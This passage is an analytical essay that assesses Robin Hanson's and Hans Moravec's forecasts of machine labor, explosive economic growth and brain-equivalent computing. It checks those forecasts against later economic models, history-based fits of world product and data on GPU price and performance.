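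The assumption that firms can build capital instantly is harder to defend. A machine workforce that doubles every ten months needs chip factories and power stations to match. If builders couldn't keep up, wages would fall more slowly and the owners of chips would gain, as in a shortage of hardware for uploads. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe this pattern: computing hardware may earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once there is enough of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can.)

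Slow construction can also help workers later. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, models robots that replace workers one for one, as Hanson's machines do. Firms in the model can immediately convert any ordinary machine into a robot, so wages drop at once and never recover. Hoon adds that when some capital, such as factory buildings, is slow to install, the arrival of robots encourages firms to build more of it, which raises wages.

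### New kinds of jobs

Hanson's model has a fixed list of job types. He admits this in one sentence near the end, just after listing reasons why the model probably understates the effects of machine intelligence. But leaving out new jobs probably makes the model overstate the harm to wages. The human wage is proportional to (1 − x) times output per head, so if people moved into new kinds of work as fast as machines took over old ones, 1 − x would stay constant and wages would keep up with output per head indefinitely. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which this balance can explain why labor's share stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation.

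Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. Trammell and Korinek add that humans have a finite set of abilities, and that machines with all of them could do any new job as well. This is convincing about what happens once machines have every human ability, but new jobs might still support wages for decades before then. If so, Hanson's model would make wages peak too early.

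### Weak links

Like Hanson's model, economists' later models mostly predict much faster growth and a labor share of income that heads toward zero once machines can do every job. Their results differ from his for the period before that point.

In Hanson's formula, each job type takes a fixed share of spending, however cheap it becomes, so if machines do 99% of job types, 99% of the pay for work goes to them. Aghion and colleagues assume that tasks are harder to swap for one another. Cheap tasks then take a shrinking share of spending, and the economy depends on its "weak links", the essential tasks that are slow to improve. If machines make half of all tasks a hundred times more plentiful, output rises tenfold in a Cobb-Douglas formula, where the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another) is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output doesn't quite double.

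In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them become so valuable. Explosive growth generally requires machines to take over all the tasks.

The history of computing is consistent with both weak links and Hanson's formula. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Weak links would explain this gap, but Hanson's formula can accommodate it too. If the exponent is 0.02, multiplying computing power by 100 million raises output by 45%,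 or roughly doubles it once other capital has grown to match. The two approaches give different predictions only when machines do a large part of all jobs.

A more serious problem for Hanson is his assumption about how fast machines improve at the jobs they take over. He assumes that the price of machine labor falls as fast as the price of computer hardware, 34.7% a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that in key sectors of the American economy, machines' task-level productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. The comparison is rough because a productivity gap isn't a fall in price, but if machine labor got only 3% cheaper each year, Hanson's equation would give growth of about 8% after the switch.

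According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of computer chips. Even 13% would be extraordinary by past standards, but the blogger expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by then. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

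Wages can still rise and then fall in an economy with weak links. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labor, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterward they drop by about 85%, because so many workers are competing for the few tasks left. More capital would delay the drop, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

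The paper also simulates several speeds of automation. If machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, collapse before automation is complete, and stay low while output grows at 18% a year. If machines learn every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, as investment catches up. The eventual outcome also depends on whether there is a limit to human advantage, a question Hanson raised in 1998. Wages eventually collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity, but they can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do. Trammell and Korinek caution that existing data can't determine how low wages would settle in such simulations.

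### What else is scarce

Hanson's claim that wages would fall as fast as computer prices has fared worst. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that a worker in an AGI economy earns what it would cost to do the same work by computer, and that labor's share of income goes to zero. But in Restrepo's model that wage levels off, and workers' total pay never drops below what it was before AGI.

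The proof uses a thought experiment in which 1% of workers move into a zone without AGI and work as people did before. They would produce as much there as they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy could gain by moving them. No such gains remain in a competitive economy, so they can't be earning less.

But people in the zone need land, buildings and tools as well as their own skills. Restrepo assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources, and accepts that the argument fails if others are scarce too, because the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. In Hanson's model, ordinary capital matters more than raw labor and another input is in fixed supply, so wages can fall.

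How fast wages fall depends partly on interest rates. Trammell and Korinek adapt Hanson's model by removing the fixed input. In their version, wages fall if the rate at which robots improve, multiplied by the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment, exceeds the growth rate of general technology. With an equipment share of one-third and Hanson's rates for computers and technology, wages fall by about 10.6% a year and halve every six and a half years instead of every two. The return on capital rises as robots improve, so owners need to earn more from each robot, which slows the fall in wages. Hanson had named rapidly rising interest rates as the exception to his rule.

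The result also requires machines to be nearly perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek analyze the case where land is in fixed supply and all technical progress goes into machines. If land receives 5% of income, wages fall only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. At that level, a 1% drop in the relative cost of machines makes firms raise the ratio of machines to people by more than 20%. If the income share is instead the 23% left over by Hanson's exponents, the threshold is about 4.3. Hanson assumed an infinite elasticity in every job open to machines.

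## Dates drawn from the history of economic growth

Hanson based his dates for fast growth on economic history. His estimate from the trend in investment differed greatly from his estimate from past jumps in the growth rate.

### Investment and the year 2150

Hanson began 1998 as a skeptic about a "singularity", which in his papers meant a period of extremely fast growth brought on by new technology. In March, in *Why growth may stay slow* (1998), he told the mailing list that better technology might barely affect growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which a journal received in April and published in June, Hanson turned the argument into a model of the supply of and demand for investment. (The letters below have different meanings from those in the machine-labor model.)

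Investors supply money only if the return makes it worth waiting. Hanson writes the return they demand as

r = p + a·g

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He bases his value of 3% for p on evolution, arguing that a parent should value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources now, because a child shares half of a parent's genes. He sets a at 1. Consumption per head was growing at 2%, so investors wanted a return of 3% + 2%, or 5%.

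The demand for investment comes from the projects that current technology makes possible. Imagine them in a line from best to worst. Investors work down the line until they reach a project that pays only just enough. If that project returns A to the world as a whole and the investor keeps a fraction i of it, then r = i·A. Hanson assumed that investors keep half, which makes A 10%. His last equation ties growth to saving:

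g + n = s·A

where n is population growth and s is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. With n at 1.4%, total growth is 3.4%, so s is 34%.

A brilliant invention may not change these numbers. Few investors own a long-term right to a project, so they race to start first. Suppose a new kind of car would return 40% a year (an invented figure) if everyone waited until the technology was mature. Because a rival could get there first, some firm starts work as soon as the project promises 5%, and racing eliminates the rest of the return. Hanson's example is Microsoft. Its control of PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments in the 1990s, but it had won that control in an open contest, where the prize made competitors try harder. Growth in this model depends on the return from the worst project that anyone funds, which a technology can raise only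 if it improves nearly every kind of investment.

Hanson thought bottlenecks made this unlikely for any single technology. Production needs land, energy, specialized machines, skilled people, distribution, legal judgments and regulators' approval, and a huge improvement in one of them does little while the others lag. If power stations could generate electricity for almost nothing, the economy would hardly change at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its transport. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but it was not getting cheaper to train people who understood both computers and a line of business. Hanson concluded that the world takes a long time to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer.

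The equations do allow explosive growth if many technologies accumulate. Let S stand for s / i, which is saving relative to the share of returns that investors keep. With a at 1, the equations combine into

g + n = S(p − n) / (1 − S)

As S approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply. (Hanson's appendix gives this formula for g alone, which looks like a slip, because his 1995 figures then produce 3.4%, the growth rate of total consumption.) Using growth rates for seven countries in 1825 and over a hundred in 1995, Hanson estimated that S had risen from 34% to 68%. At that pace, 0.2 percentage points a year, S reaches 100% around 2150. With his other values unchanged, the formula gives growth that rises slowly at first, to 4.6% in 2026, and then reaches 13% in 2100 and over 50% by 2140.

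Hanson calculated S from growth rates, as (g + n) / (p + g), rather than from measured saving. As long as population growth stays below 3%, that ratio can reach 100% only if growth becomes infinite, so extending S in a straight line to 100% assumes the explosion in advance. If consumption per head kept growing at 2% while population growth slowed to 1%, S would fall back to 60% and the method would give no date. The bottleneck argument doesn't depend on that line and has held up much better. It is an informal version of the "weak links" that economists later built into their models of automation.

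### From fifty years to 2025

In his list post, Hanson put the next growth mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The post appeared in the same month as the investment paper. He didn't show in the post how he reached these figures, but he linked to the web page where he kept drafts of his growth-mode paper.

A table that Finney later quoted from Hanson's March 2000 revision suggests where the range came from. In the table, the doubling time of world product shortened by factors of about 160, 15 and 3.7 (the last of these twice) at past changes of growth mode. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by each factor gives five weeks, one year and four years, almost exactly the range in the post.

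The 2025 date comes from the same source. In the growth model paper, Hanson calls it the median prediction of "an empirical projection of historical trends" and cites the growth-mode page. He uses it to defend his model's 45% growth rate, which readers might otherwise have rejected as absurd. That September, Finney wrote on the list that the draft suggested a move to a two-year doubling time in the next few decades, and perhaps an even more dramatic change a few years later. Hanson quoted this message in his reply.

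A median of 2025 falls about halfway through the fifty years that began in 1998, so the June and autumn forecasts may well be the same forecast stated in two ways. Only the 2150 date does not fit. In his September reply, Hanson said he had never ruled out a singularity. He had complained that its supporters offered no coherent argument, and he thought the growth trend was the strongest case he had heard. His best guess at a mechanism was that growth was limited by how fast the labor force could grow, and that uploads or AI would remove this limit. He suggested that someone formalize the idea, and three days later he announced the machine-labor model himself.

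Finney still saw a conflict six years later. In *Robin Hanson* (2004), he forwarded a new essay by Hanson to the list and asked how one computer technology could start a new growth mode if bottlenecks made that so hard. The essay contains part of an answer. Land and energy account for only a small part of world spending, but human labor accounts for about 70%, so a technology that makes labor cheap is about as broad as a technology can be. This addresses the demand for breadth well, but does less to meet the investment model's other condition, that people must be willing to save enough. At 45% growth, with population growing 1.5%, investors would demand a return of about 47%, and S would have to be 97%. Hanson had warned in the investment paper that explosive growth needs savings very close to that limit.

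### Two million years of world product

Hanson revised the growth-mode paper at least four times in 2000. He posted the March version in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), where he told the list that he now "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. In April, he called the result a "fantastic and radical prediction". The May version has the fullest set of dates.

Hanson took his data from the economic historian Brad De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) combines estimates of population with estimates of output per head. Nobody recorded output per head in prehistory, so De Long inferred it from how fast population was growing. For the years before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's population figures with two newer estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million people around 750,000 BC. The resulting series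 has 54 data points. One unit of output is the amount needed to support one person at subsistence level.

Hanson first modeled world product as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing term starts tiny but eventually makes up most of the total. In such a sum, the change from one term to the next is always fairly abrupt, but the industrial revolution took centuries. The best fit could match it only by adding a growth mode between farming and industry that Hanson couldn't name.

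His other fit replaces the plain sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For an older mode x and a newer mode y, output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* sets how sharp the changeover is. At *a* = 1 the formula is a plain sum. If *a* is very large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, and growth jumps when the new one overtakes the old. If *a* is close to zero, each mode makes the other more productive and the changeover is gradual. The fit gives a power of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It gives 0.094 for industry, which Hanson attributes to better farming freeing workers for industry and industrial technology in turn improving farming.

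| Fit | Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
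| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

The first row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson added it as a stand-in for whatever came before human economies, and admitted that it wasn't directly comparable. The two fits have the same number of adjustable parameters and similar average errors (1.8% and 1.7%), but he preferred the CES fit.

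### The growth rate implied for 2026

The strangest entry in the table is 2020, the date when industry would overtake farming as the larger mode. Industry had already been changing the world for two centuries when Hanson wrote, twenty years before that date. Finney asked in March 2000 whether farming could still outweigh industry, and whether a doubling time of 6.3 years was believable when the economy had never grown that fast. Hanson replied that the world was in the middle of the changeover, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end. In the May version, he suggested that the "new" mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the whole economy grew nearly that fast.

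This reply turns the fit into a forecast that can be checked early. In the CES formula, the growth of the whole economy is a weighted average of the growth of the two modes. A 6.3-year doubling time is 0.693 / 6.3, or 11.0% a year, and a 909-year doubling time is 0.08% a year. If w is the weight on industry,

growth = 11.0% × w + 0.08% × (1 − w)

where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a). In 2020 the modes are equal, so w is one half and growth is 5.5%. In other years, the ratio of industry's weight to farming's is e raised to the power 0.094 × (0.110 − 0.0008) × (year − 2020), or about 0.0103 for each year after 2020. For 2000 the ratio is 0.81, which puts w at 45% and growth at 5.0%. For 2026 the ratio is 1.06, w is 51.5% and growth is 5.7%.

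Hanson didn't publish these figures, but he seems to have used the same calculation. The 2004 essay supposes that the world economy is growing at 6% in 2039, just before the next mode arrives, and the formula gives 6.1% for that year. The fit implies that world product grows 4.4-fold from 1998 to 2026, while the no-change forecast, a steady 15-year doubling time, implies 3.6-fold growth. The gap is wide enough to tell from national accounts which forecast was closer.

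The changeover is also very slow. By the same formula, growth passes a tenth of its final rate around 1799 and doesn't reach nine-tenths until the 2230s. If Hanson was right about the next growth mode, it would interrupt the industrial one long before industrial growth reached its full rate.

### When the next mode would begin

To date the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would resemble the earlier ones, and treated each past mode as one draw from an unchanging distribution. He tried this with two properties of the modes. The first was how much each mode had raised world product by the time the next took over, compared with what the older modes alone would have produced. The second was how many times a mode's own term doubled while it was the largest.

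| Fit | What repeats | Dates if industry lasts as long as earlier economic modes | Date if it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rise in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES | Rise in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES | Doublings of the mode's own term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The dates in the last row follow if industry doubles as many times as an earlier mode did. Farming doubled about 7.6 times while it was the largest mode. At 6.3 years each, that many doublings of industry would take 48 years from 2020, which gives 2067 or 2068. Using hunting's 8.9 doublings or the brain's 16 instead gives the other two dates.

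Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson published them, so they are failed predictions of the assumption that produced them. Dropping them is still legitimate when asking about the future, since a growth mode that hadn't ended by 2000 can't have ended in 1976. In his preferred fit, both dates from human history were wrong under the first version of the assumption, leaving only the date from animal brains. The two dates from human history moved into the future when he assumed that a different property repeats. He reported all of this, but nothing in the data favored the second property over the first.

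He estimated the next mode's doubling time by dividing the current one by the past speedups. The sum fit gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The CES fit gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

Hanson's wording became more cautious between versions. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within the next century. By October, according to the passage in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it "could see" one. The abstract of the later version, which gives the doubling time in days instead of weeks, adds that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. He was bolder in the 2004 essay, which put the new mode within about seventy years and its doubling time between 7 and 16 days. He wrote that if the changeover were as gradual as the industrial revolution, growth might go from 6% in 2040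 to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. People who waited for proof would have very little time to buy assets before their wages fell.

In an excerpt in Econlib (2008), Hanson predicts growth 60 to 250 times as fast, with the doubling time falling from the current 15 years to between a week and a month. These numbers are inconsistent, since dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three months to three weeks. The predicted range works only if the starting point is the CES fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, a speed the world economy had not reached.

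### A test on the data up to 1900

Hanson tested his method by refitting both models to the data up to 1900 and predicting how much world product would grow by 2000. In his series, it grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold, which is impressive for a century that included two world wars. The CES model predicted only 22-fold. Its final doubling time for industry was almost exactly right, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but its date for industry becoming the larger mode was 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that timing estimates "seem less reliable than growth rate estimates."

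That admission matters for the dates, because a crossover in 2060 would move 2067 to about 2108 and 2120 to about 2161. Adding a century of excellent data had therefore shifted the forecast by about forty years. The model he preferred also did worse on the test than the one he liked less.

The success of the sum of exponentials is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson chose the form of the model after seeing the twentieth century, even if he left those numbers out of the fit. The 37-fold rise also includes some of De Long's fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, which De Long called somewhat arbitrary. Cruder methods also pass similar tests. In a 2004 discussion on Econlib, a reader named Mark Bahner drew a straight line through the growth rates of output per head between 1800 and 1900 and extended it to 2000. After he corrected an arithmetic error, the line predicted $7,500 per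 person, and the actual figure was $6,539. Extending the same line to 2100 gave $678,000. Although the line had come close for 2000, redrawing it with the twentieth century's figures included cut the forecast for 2100 to $168,000, about a quarter as much.

More importantly, no new mode began during the century the test covers, so it shows only that the models can follow a mode already under way. Hanson forecast the start of another mode. A fair test of that would be to fit the hunting and farming modes with data up to, say, 1600, and see whether the model predicted an industrial revolution. With only one earlier change of mode in human history to draw on, it could hardly have produced a useful forecast.

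### Too few transitions and poor data

Hanson's forecast rests on very few examples. Hunting, farming and industry give two transitions, and including animal brains adds a third. Even if he was right that every transition is a draw from the same distribution, the next draw would have a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the previous three, and a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the previous two. His range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore deserves a probability of 50% at best, and doubts about the data or the formula would lower it further.

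Much of the data is open to doubt. De Long found that most long-run population estimates agree, but one authority's figure for 5000 BC is eight times as high as the others. That is a difference of three doublings, and the fit has fewer than eight doublings for the whole farming era. The growth rate for hunting rests on only a few numbers: ten thousand people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and about four million when farming began. The genetic study behind the earliest figure reported that it "cannot reject exponential growth" over that period, which is a much weaker result than finding exponential growth. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wondered whether the researchers who made the estimates had assumed exponential growth, which is a reasonable worry for the hunting era.

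Hanson's revisions show how much the answer depends on these guesses. The March 2000 version still used the older prehistoric figures, and its CES fit had two slow modes before farming, the second only about ten times as fast as the first. Dividing 6.3 years by that speedup gives a next doubling time of seven months. In April he replaced the prehistoric figures, one of the slow modes disappeared, and he counted brain growth as the earlier mode instead. In the May version, all three speedups fall between 140 and 250. This "remarkably precise" agreement appeared only after these changes, and only in the CES fit. In the sum of exponentials, the speedups range from 4 to 270.

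The formula is also hard to take literally. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that in a sum of exponentials the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too small to see. If the industry term is run backward from 1903, halving every 15 years, it falls below the output of one person by the 1400s. Industry must have started at some point, but the formula doesn't include a start. Hanson's verbal account is more sensible. He suggested that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy passes some threshold of size, density or technology, as farming may have needed a dense enough population of hunters. He also noted that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and that nearly all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. But he had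 no way to measure where the next threshold was, so his account explains why modes might exist but doesn't help to date one.

Cold Takes, a blog that argues this may be humanity's most important century, accepts that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, and treats the extrapolation as a best guess if they do. That seems about right. A reader on Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it will be dead before it can be proved wrong. The same reader thought the growth model's nearer date was much bolder and said that, if it came true, it might be the greatest prediction in the history of economics. The median date had passed by December 2026 without any such change, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave even odds of the change happening by then.

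### Smooth curves and the doomsday of 2026

Growth modes are one way to describe how growth has sped up over history. The main alternative is a single curve that accelerates continuously. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

They started from the observation that exponential growth needs no contact between people. If two separate groups each grow at 1% a year, so does the total. But people copy one another's inventions, so a larger population should have more to copy and grow faster. In Roodman's notation, the rate of increase of a population y is

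dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

which means that the growth rate itself, s·y^B, rises with y. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a constant factor, 2^(−B). With B at 1, for example, the doublings might take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and infinitely many of them fit into 200 years.

The forecast Friday passed with about eight billion people alive. Population growth had been slowing for decades, from about 1.4% a year in 1995 to 1% by 2019, but the equation required it to speed up without limit. Hanson cited the forecast in 2000 as one of the "infamous warnings against taking one's model too literally". One attraction of growth modes is that no single mode reaches infinity. When he fitted a curve of von Foerster's kind to world product, its average error was 10%, over five times that of his own models, and it went to infinity in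 2004. But his models had eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so they could be expected to fit better.

Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to defend the smooth curve. He added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the later path of output, and fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. His estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and there is almost no chance that it never does. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

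The date is less well supported than the general point. Without the shocks, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). With B at 0.55, the economy would have to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later. Roodman reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate moves the date to about 2069. His curve fits the ten-thousand-year record well overall, but it fits the most recent decades badly, and the forecast has to start from those.

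The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world product has taken, and the times are hard for both kinds of model to match. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. This gradual shortening looks more like a smooth curve than a switch from a 900-year doubling time to a 15-year one, and Hanson needed a very slow changeover to match it. But the doubling after 1975 took 20 years, and the next was slower still. Doublings should keep getting shorter on a smooth curve, and also in Hanson's CES fit, where growth speeds up every year until another mode takes over.

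Roodman replies that economists have no good explanation for steady growth either. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, standard models almost never settle at a constant growth rate unless the economist imposes one. This is a fair reason not to treat the growth of the last two centuries as a law of nature. Later reports on AI and growth draw similarly limited conclusions. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase in the growth rate, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

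## Forecasts from the falling price of computing

Moravec also forecast a date by extending a trend, in his case the century-long fall in the price of computing. For this he needed to know how much computing a brain does. He estimated it from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers could already copy part of what it does.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec reckoned that the retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

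1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. As a cross-check he used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little.

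The step from retina to brain is the least certain part of the calculation. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, and an earlier version of the calculation, in *After Life*, used a compromise factor of 10,000. Moravec later used the volume ratio, arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one that is twice the size. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his estimate rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s.

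In the journal exchange where Hanson criticized the paper, another commenter, Anders Sandberg, counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Scaling by the number of neurons gives as little as 1 million MIPS. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, this 10,000-fold difference changes the forecast by 27 years.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He used these figures only to work out how small an upload's body could be (about 7 millimeters tall) and attached no date to them. His speed figure is ten times Moravec's, and his memory figure is about the same. Moravec's speed figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons achieve. He thought it was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves,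 which an upload would require.

### When $1,000 would buy enough

Moravec thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. According to his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Apple's iBook laptop cost $1,600 and managed a little over 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS per $1,000 takes 18.3 doublings, so the forecast date depends heavily on how fast computing power per dollar doubles.

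| Computing per dollar doubles every | Where the pace comes from | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Moravec's figure for the 1990s | 2018 |
| 18 months | Moravec's figure for the 1980s | 2027 |
| 2 years | Hanson's growth model; Moravec's figure for the decades before 1980 | 2036 |

Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was later than the yearly doubling he reported would imply. Hanson cited Moravec when he wrote that steady price trends would make brain-sized hardware cheap by about 2025. For that to happen, prices would have to halve roughly every 18 months, faster than the halving every two years that Hanson assumed on the same page.

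Moravec soon moved his forecast to a later date. In the 1999 article he wrote that closing the gap would take "30 or 40 years" at the present pace, which means 2029 to 2039. (At the yearly doubling he gave in the same paragraph, a millionfold gap, or 20 doublings, would close in 20 years.) An updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), gives 20 or 30 years, or 2028 to 2038, so the dates barely changed. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, dated the longer forecast to 2009 because she was working from a later copy of the update, but he had already lengthened it by 1999.

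### A graphics card from 2025

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale on 30 January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. American consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1997, so the price is close to Moravec's $1,000 in 1997 dollars, although it doesn't include the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's specifications for the card can be compared with his target in several ways.

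| Way of counting | RTX 5090 | Moravec's target | Card as a multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | 52 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.5 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 105 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.05 |
| Floating-point operations per second, using Grace's conversion | 105 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.5 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 1,676 trillion | 100 trillion | 17 |
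| Memory | 32 gigabytes | 100 terabytes | 0.0003 |

The first two rows differ because chip makers count one instruction that multiplies and then adds as two operations. The third row uses a formula that Grace took from a comparison of ordinary computers, which suggests that 100 million MIPS corresponds to about 30 trillion floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point). The formula is a rough fit, and using it here is a large extrapolation. The fourth row counts arithmetic on numbers with very few digits, which is too imprecise for most scientific work but often good enough for running a neural network.

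None of these is the correct conversion, because MIPS counts instructions regardless of how much each one does, so the result depends on the chip's design and the test program. Moravec took his MIPS from benchmark programs, while NVIDIA's figures are theoretical peaks. NVIDIA multiplies the number of processing units by their clock speed, and real programs run slower than that. The card's speed is close enough to count as a hit for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

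Moravec also expected ordinary computers to fulfill his forecast. When a reader, Dan Clemmensen, suggested adding specialized chips, Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example but thought its advantage "may be fleeting". The advantage lasted, and the forecast came true through graphics chips.

Moravec's forecast was clearly wrong about memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and noted that computers had always had about a megabyte of memory per MIPS. That ratio has since collapsed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that memory on AI chips doubles about every four years, while speed doubles every 2.3 years. AI may need far less than 100 terabytes, but the shortage still matters, because a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would fill 31 of these cards at one byte per parameter.

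The hardware claim came true at launch prices in early 2025, but a shortage has since raised prices. By September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months.

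### Did prices halve every two years?

Hanson's growth model depends on how fast computing gets cheaper rather than on a date, which makes it easier to test. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Computing per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% range of 2.24 to 2.72, so a doubling time of two years was too fast. For the chips that AI researchers used most, the doubling time was 2.07 years, though Epoch suspects that this was partly because researchers were buying better chips.

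A newer series from Epoch AI tracks how much computing buyers of AI chips got per dollar from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for inflation. The amount doubled every 1.7 years on average, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. It barely rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The series prices Google's and Amazon's chips near what they cost to make, which overstates their computing per dollar, and it ends before the price rises of 2026.

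Hanson's assumption was therefore slightly optimistic for fifteen years and slightly pessimistic for three. If the price of computing halves every 2.46 years, it falls by 28.2% a year instead of the 34.7% he assumed, which would lower the growth rate in his model after machine labor arrives from 45% to 37%.

His score depends on the baseline. If "no change" means the yearly halving of the 1990s, a fall of 69.3% a year, then his error for 2006 to 2021 is 6.5 points, the baseline's is 41.1, and he scores 0.84. But the two-year halving he assumed was also the usual pace from the war to 1980. If that pace is the baseline, his forecast is the same as "no change" and scores 0.

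### Running a model and training one

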